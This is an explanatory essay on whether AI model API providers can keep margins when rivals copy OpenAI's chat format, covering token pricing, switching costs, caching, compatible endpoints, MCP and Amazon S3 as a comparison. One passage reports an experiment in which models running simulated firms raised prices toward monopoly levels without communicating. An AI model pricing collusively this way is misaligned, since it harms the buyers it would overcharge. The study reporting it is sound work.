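# Commoditisation of AI model APIs: does a provider's advantage lie in the interface or in the model?

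## What model providers sell and why the interface may not protect them

An application programming interface, or API, is the documented set of calls that one program uses to request a service from another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through APIs. A company can use a model to draft replies to customer emails, for example, without installing it. The company's software sends each email over the internet to the provider, which runs the model on its own computers, returns a draft and charges for it.

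A product is a commodity when buyers see no difference between one seller's version and another's, so they choose on price. Sellers of commodities struggle to earn much more than their costs. This is a risk for model providers, who spend heavily on training and can recover the money only if customers pay more than it costs to run the model. According to one common argument, the interface gives them no protection because any rival can copy it. A lasting advantage would then have to come from the model itself, including the data behind it, the quality of its answers, and how far a buyer can rely on its stated confidence.

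### From a call to a bill

A call to a model API is a short structured message. It names a model, supplies the text for the model to work on (instructions, documents, the conversation so far) and sets a few options, such as a maximum answer length. The provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates one token to roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The model processes these input tokens, then produces its answer one token at a time. The reply contains the answer and a count of the tokens used.

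Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives a price for GPT-6.2 Astra of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A job with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens therefore costs $1.00 on the OpenAI model and $0.50 on the Anthropic one.

That comparison is rough because providers split text into tokens differently and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), Anthropic bills that reasoning as output. A model with a low rate can therefore still run up a large bill if it reasons at length. Buyers care about the price of a finished task, which the price list doesn't show.

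The provider does not carry a conversation over from one basic call to the next, so the customer's program has to send the earlier turns again, and the customer pays for them again as input. With prompt caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the same text is sent again. On GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. If 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens in the job above come from the cache, the bill falls from $1.00 to about $0.70, excluding the fee for storing the text. Caching gives customers a small reason to stay with one provider, since text stored at OpenAI earns no discount at Anthropic. The incentive is weak because Anthropic's caches last five minutes or an hour, and OpenAI's last half an hour or twelve hours.

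### What "interface" can mean

People use "interface" to mean at least three different things, and the argument about copying is much stronger for one of them than for the others.

In its narrowest sense, the interface is the request format, meaning the names, fields and structure of a call and its reply. Formats differ only slightly between providers, and most calls consist mainly of ordinary English that any model can process. Dhiren Navani, a software engineer, makes this point in *The Commoditization of LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He contrasts it with databases, where switching means migrating the data, adapting to another query language and moving live traffic. Narayanan and Kapur add in *Up the Stack* that routing tools, which translate a call into whichever format a provider expects, now remove most of the remaining friction.

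"Interface" can also cover services that store the customer's data. OpenAI will keep a customer's documents and search them on request, at $0.10 per gigabyte per day with the first gigabyte free. Anthropic runs agent sessions that hold their state between steps, for $0.08 per hour of running time plus token charges. A customer who leaves has to export the files, build a new search index and find a way to recreate whatever the agent had accumulated. Navani thought long-term memory would make models more valuable to businesses and harder to leave.

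A service can tie customers to a provider only while the provider maintains it. In 2022, fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own examples) looked like a promising way to keep customers, because the tuned model stays with the provider. OpenAI has since closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing tuned models will stop running when it retires the base models they were built on.

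Providers also sell products that people work in, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. A competitor can copy how these products look, but users' habits, saved histories and company contracts are harder to move. Narayanan and Kapur argue that products are not interchangeable in the way models are, and note that ChatGPT has long brought OpenAI more revenue than its API.

### The argument in steps

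With "interface" in the narrow sense, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rival can reproduce the request format cheaply.
2. Whatever rivals can reproduce cheaply earns no lasting margin.
3. Training data, calibration and model quality are costly to reproduce.
4. So a provider's lasting advantage lies in data, calibration and quality.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Good calibration is worth money to a buyer who has to decide which answers a person should check, provided that someone can measure it.

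The first step is hard to dispute. A rival needs only to write software that accepts the same fields and returns the same structure.

Step 2 is weaker, because customers may have a reason to stay with a company even when a rival can cheaply copy what it offers. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj observe that Google's search engine, Meta's social network and Amazon's store all ran on technology that competitors understood well. The three companies kept their users through good execution, steady improvement and network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Step 2 is right if it means only that the request format earns nothing by itself, but wrong if it means that a company with a copyable format can't earn a margin at all.

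Step 3 is an empirical claim, and most of the dispute since 2022 has been about it. Step 4 depends on an unstated premise that nothing besides data, calibration and quality is both hard to copy and valuable to buyers. A provider with cheaper computing or a larger sales force would be a counterexample.

### From GPT-3 to the "no moat" memo

The worry about commoditisation was at first about the providers' customers. When OpenAI opened test access to GPT-3 in 2020, developers built impressive demonstrations within weeks, and that ease was a problem for anyone hoping to found a company on one. If GPT-3 supplies most of what an AI therapy bot does, a hundred firms can offer nearly the same bot. They then compete on marketing, and the profit goes to the advertising platforms and to OpenAI.

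Within two years, people were applying the same reasoning to the providers. Training a model is expensive but answering one more query is cheap, and several companies seemed able to reach any given level of quality within about a year of each other. *Competition in Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts these providers with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A developer who comes to AWS for cheap storage then adopts a dozen connected products, and only the most dissatisfied customers would take the trouble to move them all elsewhere. General-purpose models don't come with connected products like these. The more general the models become, the more easily one replaces another, so providers are left to compete on capability and price. On this account, capability depends mostly on how much capital a company can raise.

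In *Commoditization of Large Language Models*, Rickard questioned whether GPT-3's training data was hard to copy. The model learned mainly from public text, including 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as well as Reddit submissions, books and Wikipedia. Rickard thought a competitor could easily recreate the unreleased parts and train the model from scratch for about $12 million. If so, step 3 was already false for GPT-3.

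Sceptics answered with a comparison to the web. Anyone can duplicate a website, and nobody owns the protocols underneath, yet some internet companies became enormously profitable. Nicolas (2026) still makes this argument in *The moat is moot*, adding email and text messaging as examples of concentrated industries built on open standards. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI companies cannot make money, but a weaker defence of the API business, because the internet companies made their money from search, social networks and logistics built on the protocols, not from charging for the protocols themselves.

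The best-known statement of the argument is a memo that a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau, circulated in early April 2023. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", Warren Buffett's term for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

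Sernau's evidence came from the weeks after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked. Meta had given researchers restricted access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and in early March someone put them online. Volunteers began adapting the model on ordinary computers with low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, which can make an update several thousand times smaller. A group of universities trained a version called Vicuna for about $300. Berkeley trained another, Koala, for about $100, and people preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and he urged Google to publish the weights of its own smaller models.

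The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The $100 cost of a training run that starts from LLaMA excludes what Meta had already paid to train LLaMA itself. The Vicuna team used GPT-4 to judge the answers, a method Sernau himself called suspect. Azoulay and colleagues warn against taking such claims of parity at face value while well-validated tests are lacking.

People often cite the memo in support of the commodity argument, but it conflicts with half of that argument. Sernau wrote little about interfaces and focused on the model. If outsiders can match a model's quality for a few hundred dollars, that quality protects a provider no better than the request format does. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Model commoditization and product moats*, accepted this point in 2024, after four GPT-4-class models had appeared within weeks. But he rejected the memo's conclusion, arguing that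 companies whose users return every day have a moat in the data and habits those users build up.

### Complementary assets

Azoulay and colleagues offer the most developed alternative. They start from the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that who profits from an innovation depends on who controls the knowledge itself and who controls the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to turn that knowledge into something customers will pay for. In one of their examples, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the insulin market through their brands and distribution, more than two decades after key patents on synthetic insulin expired.

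For AI models they list six such assets:

- computing power for training
- the capacity to run models for customers at scale
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks, the standard tests by which buyers compare models
- training data that is not public
- feedback from users, which improves the model and so attracts more users

They expect neither patents nor secrecy to keep rivals out for long. But they expect the largest firms to hold on to these assets, so they predict a concentrated market in which newcomers mostly build applications on other companies' models.

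They interpret the LLaMA leak accordingly. By their count, 30% of the language models introduced by startups and academic groups by the end of 2023 descended from LLaMA, so the knowledge had clearly spread beyond Meta. Customers still kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta could also give away its weights without giving away the means to train the next version. For that training, it planned to have 350,000 specialised chips by the end of 2024, worth roughly $10 billion at retail prices.

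This view overlaps with the commodity argument, since both lists include private training data and user feedback. The two disagree about the other four assets, and the evidence on those is mixed. A company without a data centre can rent one. Inference hosts, companies that run models for customers and often did not train them, sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download subject to a licence. Their existence suggests that the capacity to serve a model is not especially scarce. However, few companies can pay to train a new frontier model.

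Azoulay and colleagues also saw one way to avoid concentration, in which a "rogue" giant gives its models away for strategic reasons. They had Meta in mind, but Evans notes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that Meta has since abandoned Llama. Cheap open-weight models are still available, many of them from Chinese developers.

### How much a better model can charge

Suppose two providers sell identical answers, and each pays $2 in computing to complete a task. If both charge $4, either can win every customer by charging $3.99. The other then drops to $3.98, and the price cuts continue until they reach $2, below which every task loses money. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

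Narayanan and Kapur think the sale of model output comes unusually close to these conditions. At least three companies offer models of similar ability at similar cost, each can serve the whole market, they can change prices at will, and customers can switch easily. A price near running cost would leave almost nothing to pay for data centres and training. Narayanan and Kapur use estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that investment in five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

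The Bertrand model assumes a single round of pricing, no switching costs and identical products. Two of these assumptions are easy to relax.

Let *c* be the cost of completing one task, equal for both providers. Let the quality gap, Δ, be the extra amount that a buyer would pay per task for the better model, and let the switching cost, *s*, be what it costs the buyer, per task, to move to the other provider. Consider a buyer who already uses the better model. If the rival's answer is worth *v* to this buyer, the incumbent's is worth *v* + Δ. Staying with the incumbent at price *p* gives the buyer a net benefit of *v* + Δ − *p*. Moving to a rival that charges *r* gives *v* − *r* − *s*. The buyer stays as long as *p* is no higher than *r* + Δ + *s*. Since the rival can cut its price to *c* before it starts to lose money, the most that the incumbent can charge is

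*p* = *c* + Δ + *s*

Suppose *c* is $2, Δ is $3 and *s* is $0.50. A gap of $3 could arise if the weaker model gets 11 tasks in 100 wrong, the better one gets 5 wrong, and each mistake costs the buyer $50 to repair. A switching cost of $0.50 could come from $5,000 of engineering work spread over 10,000 tasks. The incumbent can then charge up to $5.50. The table shows what happens when Δ, *s* or both are zero. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

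| Situation | Δ | *s* | Highest price | Profit per task | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, some cost to leave | $3.00 | $0.50 | $5.50 | $3.50 | 64% |
| Equal models, some cost to leave | $0 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 20% |
| Better model, free to leave | $3.00 | $0 | $5.00 | $3.00 | 60% |
| Equal models, free to leave | $0 | $0 | $2.00 | $0 | 0% |

In these terms, the commodity argument is that *s* is close to zero, so any margin has to come from Δ. Sernau's memo effectively adds that Δ is disappearing too. Narayanan and Kapur broadly accept both claims for bare model output and expect providers to respond by raising *s*, through products and stored data that customers cannot easily leave.

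Azoulay and colleagues' argument concerns *c*, the cost of completing the task, which the rule assumes is the same for everyone. The rival's cost limits the incumbent's price. If the incumbent's better computing infrastructure lets it complete the task for $1.50, against the rival's $2, it can still charge $5.50, and it earns $4.00 instead of $3.50.

In Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo describe the same limit, with open-weight models putting a ceiling on what the leading companies can charge. That ceiling can be high. In their example, MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Some buyers evidently valued the difference highly or found it costly to switch. The buyer's return sets a second limit. Evans places the price of tokens somewhere between the seller's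 marginal cost and that return, so a buyer will not pay $5.50 for a task worth only $4 to them, however poor the alternatives.

The rule describes a single period, but real providers plan over several. A provider may sell below cost this year to win customers it can charge more next year because switching is costly, so a low price does not prove that the product is a commodity. New customers have no old code to rewrite, so *s* gives a provider no hold over them, and in a market that doubles every few months, most of the business may be new. Δ also shrinks as rivals catch up, sometimes through distillation (training on the leader's outputs).

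It also wrongly treats all buyers as identical. Suppose the better model is worth an extra $3 to half of the buyers and nothing extra to the rest, with *s* still at $0.50. At $5.50 the incumbent sells to half the market and earns an average of $1.75 per potential task. At $2.50 it sells to everyone but earns only $0.50 per task, so it does better to keep the high price and lose half its customers. The same split can occur within a single firm, since many companies use several providers at once (economists call this multi-homing) and can send easy tasks to the cheap model and hard ones to the expensive one. A provider can therefore lose much of its market share while keeping its margins, so evidence about one is not enough to judge the other.

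### Four questions for any API

The answers to four questions about the history of an API business, whether it sells storage, maps or language models, give some indication of which terms in the rule were large.

1. **Was the interface copied?** If no rival ever offered a compatible request format, the case says little about what happens when one does.
2. **Did customers move?** Customers who stayed put after a cheaper copy appeared had either a switching cost or a reason to prefer the original.
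3. **Did prices and margins hold?** Prices alone can mislead, because a provider whose costs fall by half can halve its prices and keep the same gross margin.
4. **What did the leader have that the copies lacked?** The commodity argument predicts data, calibration or quality. Cheaper infrastructure, stored customer files or a well-placed sales force would count in favour of Azoulay and colleagues, or of Narayanan and Kapur.

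## OpenAI's chat format and how rivals copied it

OpenAI's rivals have copied its request format. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, all run endpoints (server addresses) that accept requests from programs written to use OpenAI. Free software lets anyone with a suitable computer run one too. How easily a customer can leave OpenAI then depends on how much their program relies on besides the request format.

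### From text completion to chat messages

OpenAI's first API, which opened to a limited group of testers in June 2020, took a piece of text and returned a continuation. OpenAI (2020) called it a "text in, text out" interface. A developer who wanted to translate English into French could supply a few pairs of translated sentences, add a new English sentence and let the model continue the pattern. The format had almost no structure for rivals to copy. Developers had to invent their own way of marking where the instructions ended and the examples began.

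In March 2023 OpenAI introduced chat completions, the format that rivals went on to copy. A program sends a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the customer's words and "assistant" for the model's earlier answers. A minimal request has one message:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.1-sol",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Summarise this complaint in one sentence: ..."}
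  ]
}
```

The program sends this to OpenAI's server with a secret key that identifies the account to bill. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explains that the model still reads a single sequence of tokens, which OpenAI's servers create from the messages.

Customers adopted the format within months. By July 2023 it accounted for 97% of the use of GPT models through OpenAI's API, according to company figures in ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). Price probably mattered as much as convenience, since the first chat model cost $2 per million tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI charged for its existing GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI attributed the low price to a 90% cut in its costs since December 2022, so the price drop is not a sign that copying by rivals had squeezed its margin.

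### Three values to change

Google's *OpenAI compatibility* shows that a developer can send the same request to Google by changing three lines, which set the server address, the key and the model name. The developer can keep using OpenAI's client library, the package of code that builds requests and reads replies. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* gives much the same instructions, with one extra setting for some types of key. In the request above, "gpt-6.1-sol" would become "gemini-3.8-flash" or "claude-opus-5-5", and the message would stay the same.

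DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format and in Anthropic's, which differs slightly. DeepSeek's *Your First API Call* lists a separate address for each. Programs written for Anthropic don't even need to change the model name. DeepSeek answers requests for a Claude Opus model with its V4 Pro model and requests for other Claude models with its Flash model, according to its *Using the Anthropic API*. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can run on DeepSeek's models this way.

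Companies that host open-weight models don't have to write any of this themselves. vLLM, a free program for running such models, includes a server that works with OpenAI's client library. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* lists support for the original text completions, chat completions and the newer Responses API. An older edition, *OpenAI Compatible Server*, listed tool calls as unsupported, meaning that the model could not request actions from the customer's program, such as looking up an order. The vLLM developers have since added support for them. The shared format also made it practical for marketplaces such as OpenRouter to sell many companies' models through one interface.

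### What the copies leave out

The compatible endpoints handle basic requests the same way but differ in the optional settings. The table lists the main gaps that the providers documented in the second half of 2026.

| Endpoint | Accepts but ignores | Rejects or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI format | Reasoning effort, random seed, token probabilities, strict schemas for tool calls | Audio and file inputs, several answers to one request, prompt caching |
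| Google, OpenAI format | Unlisted settings for image generation | Uploading and downloading files for batch jobs |
| DeepSeek, OpenAI format with reasoning on | Temperature, penalties for repetition | Tool conversations that omit the model's earlier reasoning |
| DeepSeek, Anthropic format | Caching instructions, reasoning budgets, addresses of outside tool servers | Results from hosted code execution |
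| vLLM | | Choice of detail level for images |

A setting that the endpoint ignores can do more harm than one it rejects, because the program keeps running. Suppose a program requests the probability of each token from OpenAI and sends the least certain answers to a person for checking. Anthropic's endpoint accepts the same request but returns no probabilities, so a carelessly written program might stop sending anything for review. The endpoint also ignores the setting that makes tool calls strictly follow a given structure, so the calls usually follow it but are not guaranteed to.

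Some gaps cost nothing. DeepSeek ignores instructions about what to cache, for example, but it caches repeated text anyway.

In October 2026, Anthropic described its copy of OpenAI's chat format as mainly for testing and comparing models, and not "production-ready" for most uses. Google still labels its version a beta. Anthropic's documentation listed the setting for structured replies as ignored in October, but by November the endpoint accepted one variant of the setting and rejected the others.

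Contributors to Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, ran into these limits. Using the OpenAI format had let them connect to Anthropic with little work, but it gave them no access to prompt caching or Claude's reasoning settings. They proposed writing a separate connection to Anthropic's own API to get those features.

### Why rivals can copy the format

The closest legal precedent in the United States is Google v. Oracle, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Google wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to use familiar commands when writing for its Android phone system, so it copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which names the available commands and specifies how a program calls them. Google wrote its own code to carry out the commands. Oracle, which owned the rights to Java, sued for copyright infringement.

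The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers declaring code, and ruled 6–2 that Google's copying was fair use. The majority stressed that the copied lines were functional, made up only 0.4% of the Java code at issue, and were used on a new kind of platform. It also worried that enforcing the copyright would let Oracle control what programmers could do with skills they had already learned.

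Part of that reasoning fits the chat format well, because the format has far fewer names than Java and thousands of developers have learned them. The reasoning about market harm fits badly. The Court thought Android was not a market substitute for Java's existing products, whereas Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek use OpenAI's format to compete for the same customers. If a court accepted that copyright covered the format, OpenAI would have a stronger argument about market harm than Oracle had.

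OpenAI might not get that far. US copyright law excludes methods of operation, and in Lotus v. Borland (1995) a federal appeals court ruled that a spreadsheet program's menu commands were such a method. In SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012), the EU's top court similarly held that copyright in a program does not cover its functions, programming language or data file formats.

OpenAI has also made the copying easier by releasing its client library under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code. It stands to gain from tolerating the copying, because if every beginner's tutorial uses OpenAI's format, OpenAI is the natural first provider to try.

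### Getting a working program to behave the same

Changing three lines is enough to get an answer, but a company that depends on the program has to check that it still works properly. Even settings with the same name can work differently. Temperature, for example, controls how random an answer is, and developers often lower it to get more consistent results. Anthropic's newer models reject values below 1. DeepSeek's models accept any value but ignore it while reasoning, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*.

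Reasoning settings vary more, and they affect the bill. A program written for OpenAI can request minimal, low, medium or high effort. Google treats "minimal" as "low" for Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic's compatible endpoint ignores the effort setting. In mid-2026 DeepSeek ran V4 Pro at high effort when a customer asked for low, though it planned to revise this mapping that August. Settings can also differ between providers of the same model. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek* describes a switch called "enable_thinking", which DeepSeek's own API does not use.

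Tool calls can break a program outright. When DeepSeek's model reasons before using a tool, the customer's program must send that reasoning back with every later request. A program that saves only the visible answer gets an error. Some programs force the model to use a tool instead of replying with ordinary text, but Claude Opus 5.5 rejects that instruction.

These problems are fairly quick to find and fix, but differences in how the models behave take longer. Anthropic warns that a heavily adjusted prompt is probably tuned to OpenAI's models, and suggests reworking it for Claude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a pricing experiment, shows how far models can diverge when given the same instructions. Small models from four providers ran competing firms in a simulated market. All four received the same prompt through the chat completions format and could not communicate with one another.

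When Claude ran every firm, the firms captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Gemini's firms captured 72% and DeepSeek's 24%. GPT's firms captured none because they set prices so high that they lost too many customers. A company that tested a pricing tool on one of these models would learn little about how the tool would behave on another.

The amount of retesting depends on how close the models' error rates are. In the earlier example, one model gets 11 tasks in 100 wrong and the other gets 5 wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs to check about 320 answers from each model. If the error rates are 6% and 5%, it needs to check more than 8,000 from each. Giving both models the same tasks lowers these numbers somewhat.

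If a person paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to check each answer, the smaller test costs about $1,300. That adds 13 cents to the switching cost *s* when spread over 10,000 tasks, but about a tenth of a cent when spread over a million. The larger test would cost more than $32,000, which few small customers would pay to rule out a one-point difference. Some would switch without testing, and others would stay. The need to retest therefore makes switching harder for small, cautious customers than for large ones.

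Customers who stay with one provider also have to retest, because providers retire models. OpenAI guaranteed the first dated version of its chat model for only about three months. DeepSeek set July 2026 as the end date for the two model names that its early customers had used. Since customers who stay must do much of this work anyway, *s* should include only the extra work of switching providers.

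### Moving a long conversation

A customer who switches to another model loses their prompt cache, even if the new provider's API is perfectly compatible. With prompt caching, the provider stores the intermediate numbers that the model computed from the text, and can reuse them only if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Another model can't use these numbers because they depend on the first model's weights, so it has to process the text again.

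Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured how much work this saves. They gave about 65,000 tokens of text to a small open-weight model running on a laptop graphics chip. The model took 48 seconds to respond without a cache and 0.2 seconds with one, and the cost fell by a factor of 237. A frontier provider's figures would differ, but the saving explains how a provider can afford a steep discount on cached text.

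They then measured what a customer loses by switching providers in the middle of a conversation. They sent the same history to two commercial APIs: a DeepSeek Flash model, standing in for the existing provider, which had the history in its cache, and Qwen3.8 Flash, the new provider's model, which was receiving it for the first time. They repeated this 20 times at each of three history lengths, with a unique marker in every sentence so that the new provider could not reuse text from an earlier round.

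| Length of history | New provider, compared with incumbent's cached price | New provider, compared with incumbent's uncached price |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% more | 46.8% less |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% more | 44.3% less |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% more | 44.2% less |

Lu and colleagues interpret the premium as the value of the incumbent's cache because of the results in the last column. The new provider was cheaper when neither had the text stored. At 100,000 tokens, the new provider's uncached price per token was about 20 times the incumbent's cached price, and it split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens, which together would make it about 28 times as expensive. The measured ratio was about 25 because both companies also charged full price for the new question and the answer. The experiment covered only two providers, so the percentages could be quite different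 for another pair.

The percentages also make the cost sound larger than it is. At Qwen's list price, sending the 100,000-token history costs about 1.6 cents, while staying would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. The difference is larger with frontier models, but still small. A history of that length costs 4 cents from the cache on GPT-6.2 Astra and 40 cents as new input on Claude Opus 5.5, ignoring storage fees and differences in how the two split text into tokens. The customer pays the extra 36 cents once, after which Anthropic can cache the history too. Over another 50 calls, that adds less than a cent to each.

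A customer who waits until the conversation ends avoids even that, because a new conversation has no history to carry over. For a customer who switches partway through, the delay may matter more than the price. With 200,000 tokens of history, the incumbent began to answer in 1.5 seconds and the new provider in 71. The new provider still took 41 seconds after it had cached the text, so most of the gap comes from its slower service.

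Lu and colleagues suggest a portable discount, under which a new provider would charge less for older parts of an imported conversation. If the rate fell 5% with each round of age, importing a ten-round history would cost about 20% less. No provider offers this. The new provider would still have to process all the text, and it would need proof of how old each part was.

### Conversations and tools held by the provider

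OpenAI has tried to offer more than a format that others can copy. Its Assistants API, introduced in late 2023, kept conversations on OpenAI's servers, searched customers' files and ran code for them. Customers' programs no longer had to send the whole history with each call, but customers who wanted to leave OpenAI now had to get their stored material out.

According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, and customers had to move to the Responses API. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, OpenAI had promised a guide that would let developers preserve all their data. When the guide appeared, OpenAI said it would not provide an automated tool for moving stored conversations. It also warned that reusable prompts, its suggested replacement for stored assistants, were being phased out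 too.

Even customers who had accepted the tie to OpenAI therefore had to migrate their code while staying with OpenAI. A company that has to rewrite its application anyway has less to lose by considering a rival. The rewriting is also getting easier. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an OpenAI tool that finds old chat completions calls in a customer's code, edits them, runs the tests and submits the changes for review. OpenAI built it to move customers to the Responses API, but a rival could build a similar tool to move them away from OpenAI.

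The Responses API can also store conversations, and others have copied its format. vLLM supports it, and DeepSeek documents how to set its reasoning controls in that format. The services behind the format are harder to reproduce. In September 2026 OpenAI added a browser, which it hosts, to its new Agents API so that models can carry out tasks on websites. In November it released healthcare versions of its models for the Responses API, and these search a dedicated index of medical sources, as OpenAI's *Changelog* records. A rival can accept requests in the same format, but it has to build its own browser service or medical index to fulfil them.

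OpenAI has not withdrawn its models from the older format to push customers towards these services. It released GPT-6.1 Sol through both chat completions and the Responses API, so customers who want only the model can still buy it through the interface that is easiest to switch away from.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic published in November 2024, works against one part of this strategy. It gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. If five applications each need to use 20 tools, they require 100 separate connections without a standard but only 25 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

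The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, which lists the available actions and the information each one needs. The AI application passes that list to the model. If the model calls an action, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. A company that has connected its order database this way can replace the model without changing the connection.

OpenAI and Google both adopted MCP in 2025, and Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that December. OpenAI now advertises MCP support as a reason to move to the Responses API. That API stores customers' conversations, but it also supports a standard that makes it easier for customers to take their tools elsewhere.

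How much MCP helps a company switch providers depends on whether the provider or the company's own program contacts the MCP servers. Anthropic's API lets a company list MCP servers in a request, and Anthropic then contacts them. DeepSeek ignores that list, though it accepts the rest of the request. A company whose own program contacts the servers avoids this problem, because DeepSeek's model then receives ordinary tool descriptions. MCP does not transfer stored conversations or replace OpenAI's browser, and the new model may still choose the wrong tool.

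## Amazon S3: a copied storage interface

Amazon's Simple Storage Service, or S3, stores files for other companies' software. A photo-sharing app, for example, can send each picture to S3 and fetch it again when someone opens the album. Amazon launched S3 in March 2006, and nearly every rival has since adopted its request format. Amazon still runs a large and profitable cloud business, so S3 is a good test of the claim that a company can't earn a lasting margin from an interface its rivals can copy.

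### A format with few parts

S3 stores files as objects in containers called buckets. A program saves an object with a PUT request, which specifies the bucket and the object's name and contents, and retrieves it with a GET request. Other requests delete objects or list the contents of a bucket. The program signs each request with a secret key that identifies the account.

Because Amazon was early, developers wrote backup programs, website tools and code libraries for its format. A rival that accepts the same calls can offer its customers all of that software from the first day. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advertises this benefit for its storage service, R2. Backblaze launched its B2 service in 2015 with its own format, then added an S3-compatible one in 2020. Wasabi also sells S3-compatible storage, and MinIO makes software for running it on a company's own machines. Last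 Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, says effectively all such services are compatible with S3. To move a program from one to another, a developer changes the server address and the keys, much as with OpenAI's chat format.

### The price of a terabyte

In Amazon's main US regions, S3 costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, plus 9 cents for each gigabyte transferred to the internet. The first 100 gigabytes transferred out each month are free, according to Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026*. Cloudflare charges 1.5 cents per gigabyte per month for storage and nothing for transferring data out. The table shows the cost of storing one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) for a month and then transferring it all out, excluding the small fees for individual requests.

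| | Amazon S3 | Cloudflare R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1,000 × $0.023 = $23 | 1,000 × $0.015 = $15 |
| Moving the data out | 900 × $0.09 = $81 | $0 |
| Total | $104 | $15 |

Backblaze went lower still in October 2023, when it set B2's price at $6 per terabyte per month and made downloads free up to three times the amount stored. The same terabyte would then have cost $6. Wasabi has no transfer fee either, but it expects customers to download no more each month than they store. MinIO's customers supply their own disks, so their costs depend mostly on hardware.

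### Did customers move?

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), completed an investigation of cloud services in July 2025. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Large customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they still tend to spend most of their money with one main provider. These findings cover rented servers, databases and other services as well as storage, so they don't show how many S3 customers moved only their files.

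Customers who stay are not necessarily locked in. Some large customers quoted in the CMA's *Appendix O* had never considered leaving because they had only recently joined or were happy with the service. Switching costs also can't explain why new customers choose AWS. UK spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020 to 2024, which gave rivals plenty of new business to compete for. AWS lost some of its share of basic cloud infrastructure in that period, while Microsoft and Google gained share. But in 2024 AWS and Microsoft each held between 30% and 40% of that market across the UK and the European Economic Area, and the CMA's data on new customers suggested that their lead would last.

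### Did prices and margins hold?

Amazon charged 15 cents per gigabyte per month when S3 opened and had cut the price to 2.3 cents by the end of 2016. When Cloudflare opened R2 to all customers in 2022 at 1.5 cents, Amazon did not match that price.

The list prices that AWS, Microsoft and Google charged for data transfer also barely changed in the five years to January 2024, according to the CMA's *Appendix M*, although bandwidth had become far cheaper over several decades (Hogg and Bulla, 2026, *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*). Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the fees to recover its costs, but the CMA's *Appendix P Egress fees internal documents* reports that Microsoft's internal documents gave revenue and margin at least as much weight as cost in decisions about data transfer.

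Amazon reports profits for AWS as a whole, but not for S3. In 2024 AWS made $39.8 billion in operating income on sales of $107.6 billion, a margin of 37%. That is after research, sales and administrative costs, so the gross margin must be higher. The CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. However, AWS sells servers, databases, AI models and much else, so S3 could be much more or much less profitable than the average.

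### What Amazon had that the copies lacked

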